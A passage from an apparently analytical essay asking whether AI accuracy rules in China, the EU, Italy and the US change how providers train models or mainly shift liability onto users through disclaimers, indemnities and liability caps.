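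DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 days to report on them. PPC Land notes that the report doesn't have to show a measurable fall in errors. If the company breaks its promises, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to €10 million. The authority could enforce those promises more effectively if it had required DeepSeek to run the same factual test before and after the changes.

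### What the American settlements required

The American settlements affect testing more than training. Workado, DoNotPay and Pieces must be able to back up or explain what they advertise, but none of them has to reduce its error rate. A company can comply by improving its product, publishing a less favorable figure or no longer advertising one.

The rule may still lead to better testing at companies that want to advertise accuracy, because the evidence file described earlier is useful to engineers as well as lawyers.

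The GSA clause lets agencies test models themselves, so it could provide stronger evidence in future. But it is too new for anyone to attribute a change in training to it.

### The reasons developers give for factuality tests

American developers were reporting factuality tests before these rules applied. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023 about two weeks before Italy's ban, said that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reported that the model's reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65% lower than the earlier o3 model's. It described reducing hallucinations as a training goal and did not cite a legal duty.

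The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, ranked declining to answer above giving a wrong answer, and ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome. The stated reason was that users need reliable help. A company might leave its legal reasons out of a public document, so their absence doesn't prove that lawyers had no influence. But voluntary reporting from before a rule existed is poor evidence of the rule's effect.

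In China, DeepSeek has published a description of its training methods that lists better data, improved alignment and retrieval as ways to reduce hallucinations. In it, DeepSeek calls hallucination a challenge for the whole industry and says it can't guarantee that its models will avoid it. The document mentions legal compliance in its discussion of copyright, trade secrets and privacy, but doesn't cite Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures as a reason for the company's accuracy work or give a hallucination rate.

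DeepSeek made the disclosure while Beijing was increasing its oversight of AI, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. Official pressure may therefore have encouraged the company to describe its methods, even if it would have used them anyway.

### Why national error rates would prove little

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to which rules influenced it, because providers offer many of the same models in several jurisdictions. A lower hallucination rate among Chinese, European or American models is therefore weak evidence that the rules there worked. Pan and Xu, Cui and colleagues, and *InfoOps Bench* each run the same test on different models, but they mostly measure political content or compliance. They can't show which country's models are more accurate on medicine, law or history.

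A fairer study could compare a Chinese company's public chatbot with the downloadable version of the same model, since some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. Researchers could ask both versions the same factual questions in Chinese, without web search, and repeat the test after each update. If the public chatbot made fewer errors, the provider must have added something to the service that improved its accuracy. Researchers would still need documents or interviews to find out whether the filing procedure was the reason.

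Researchers could use the same approach in the EU by testing a recruitment tool before and after December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply to it. They could also test a similar tool sold only outside the EU to estimate how much the first tool would have improved without the rule.

### Contract terms that put the risk on users

Providers also respond to legal risk through their contracts. DeepSeek tells users that its output is for reference only and that they shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to act.

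In its agreement with the Italian authority, Mistral promised to strengthen a similar disclaimer by adding a section to its terms saying that its products are not authoritative sources and that users must not treat them as their only source of truth. The regulator wanted consumers to understand the risk, but the wording will also help Mistral argue that a user who relied on a false answer was careless.

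OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 made users responsible for checking whether output was accurate and suitable. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Business customers also had to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims arising from their use of the service.

Suppose a letting agency uses a chatbot under such terms to check prospective tenants, and the chatbot falsely describes one of them as a fraudster. The tenant might sue both the agency and OpenAI. If the indemnity is valid and covers the claim, the agency would have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own. The agency could recover little from OpenAI because of the limit on liability, even though it had no control over the model's training.

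But the contract terms can't remove the tenant's rights, because the tenant never agreed to them. The EU's new product liability rules override disclaimers for the injuries those rules cover, and consumer law may invalidate other terms. Large customers can negotiate better terms, as the US government did, but a small letting agency probably couldn't.

### Changed practice or shifted liability?

The best argument that mandates change practice starts with China's political-content rules. The regulator tests for specific kinds of answers and can delay a launch. Companies responded by filtering data, adjusting models and paying for outside tests, and researchers found large differences on the subjects the rules cover. Italy's 2023 order also quickly changed ChatGPT, and Meta delayed its training plans under Irish pressure. Xu, who compares the Chinese and European rules on hallucination, considers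 China's measures more practical to implement. These cases suggest that an accuracy rule could also work if a regulator tested for errors and could keep a bad product off the market.

Even measures that look superficial may help. A warning beside a medical answer could persuade a parent to read the medicine packet, and a correction form gives someone like Holmen a way to stop a false accusation. A company that has to keep test records may discover errors it would otherwise miss.

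Those who think the rules mainly shift liability can point to what providers had to do about accuracy. China's assessors read documents, Italy asked for warnings and a progress report, and the American settlements regulate the claims companies make. Courts in Hangzhou and Georgia accepted warnings and general precautions as evidence of care. A provider can meet most of these demands without lowering its error rate, while telling users in its contracts to check everything. Its models may still improve, but on this view the cause would be competition.

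For general chatbots, the second argument fits the evidence better so far. The political-content rules show that regulators can influence training, but no authority has applied comparable pressure to reduce ordinary factual errors. Article 15 of the AI Act could create that pressure for high-risk systems from December 2027, because providers will have to test them against a threshold before release. Its effect will depend largely on whether authorities reject thresholds that are too easy to meet.
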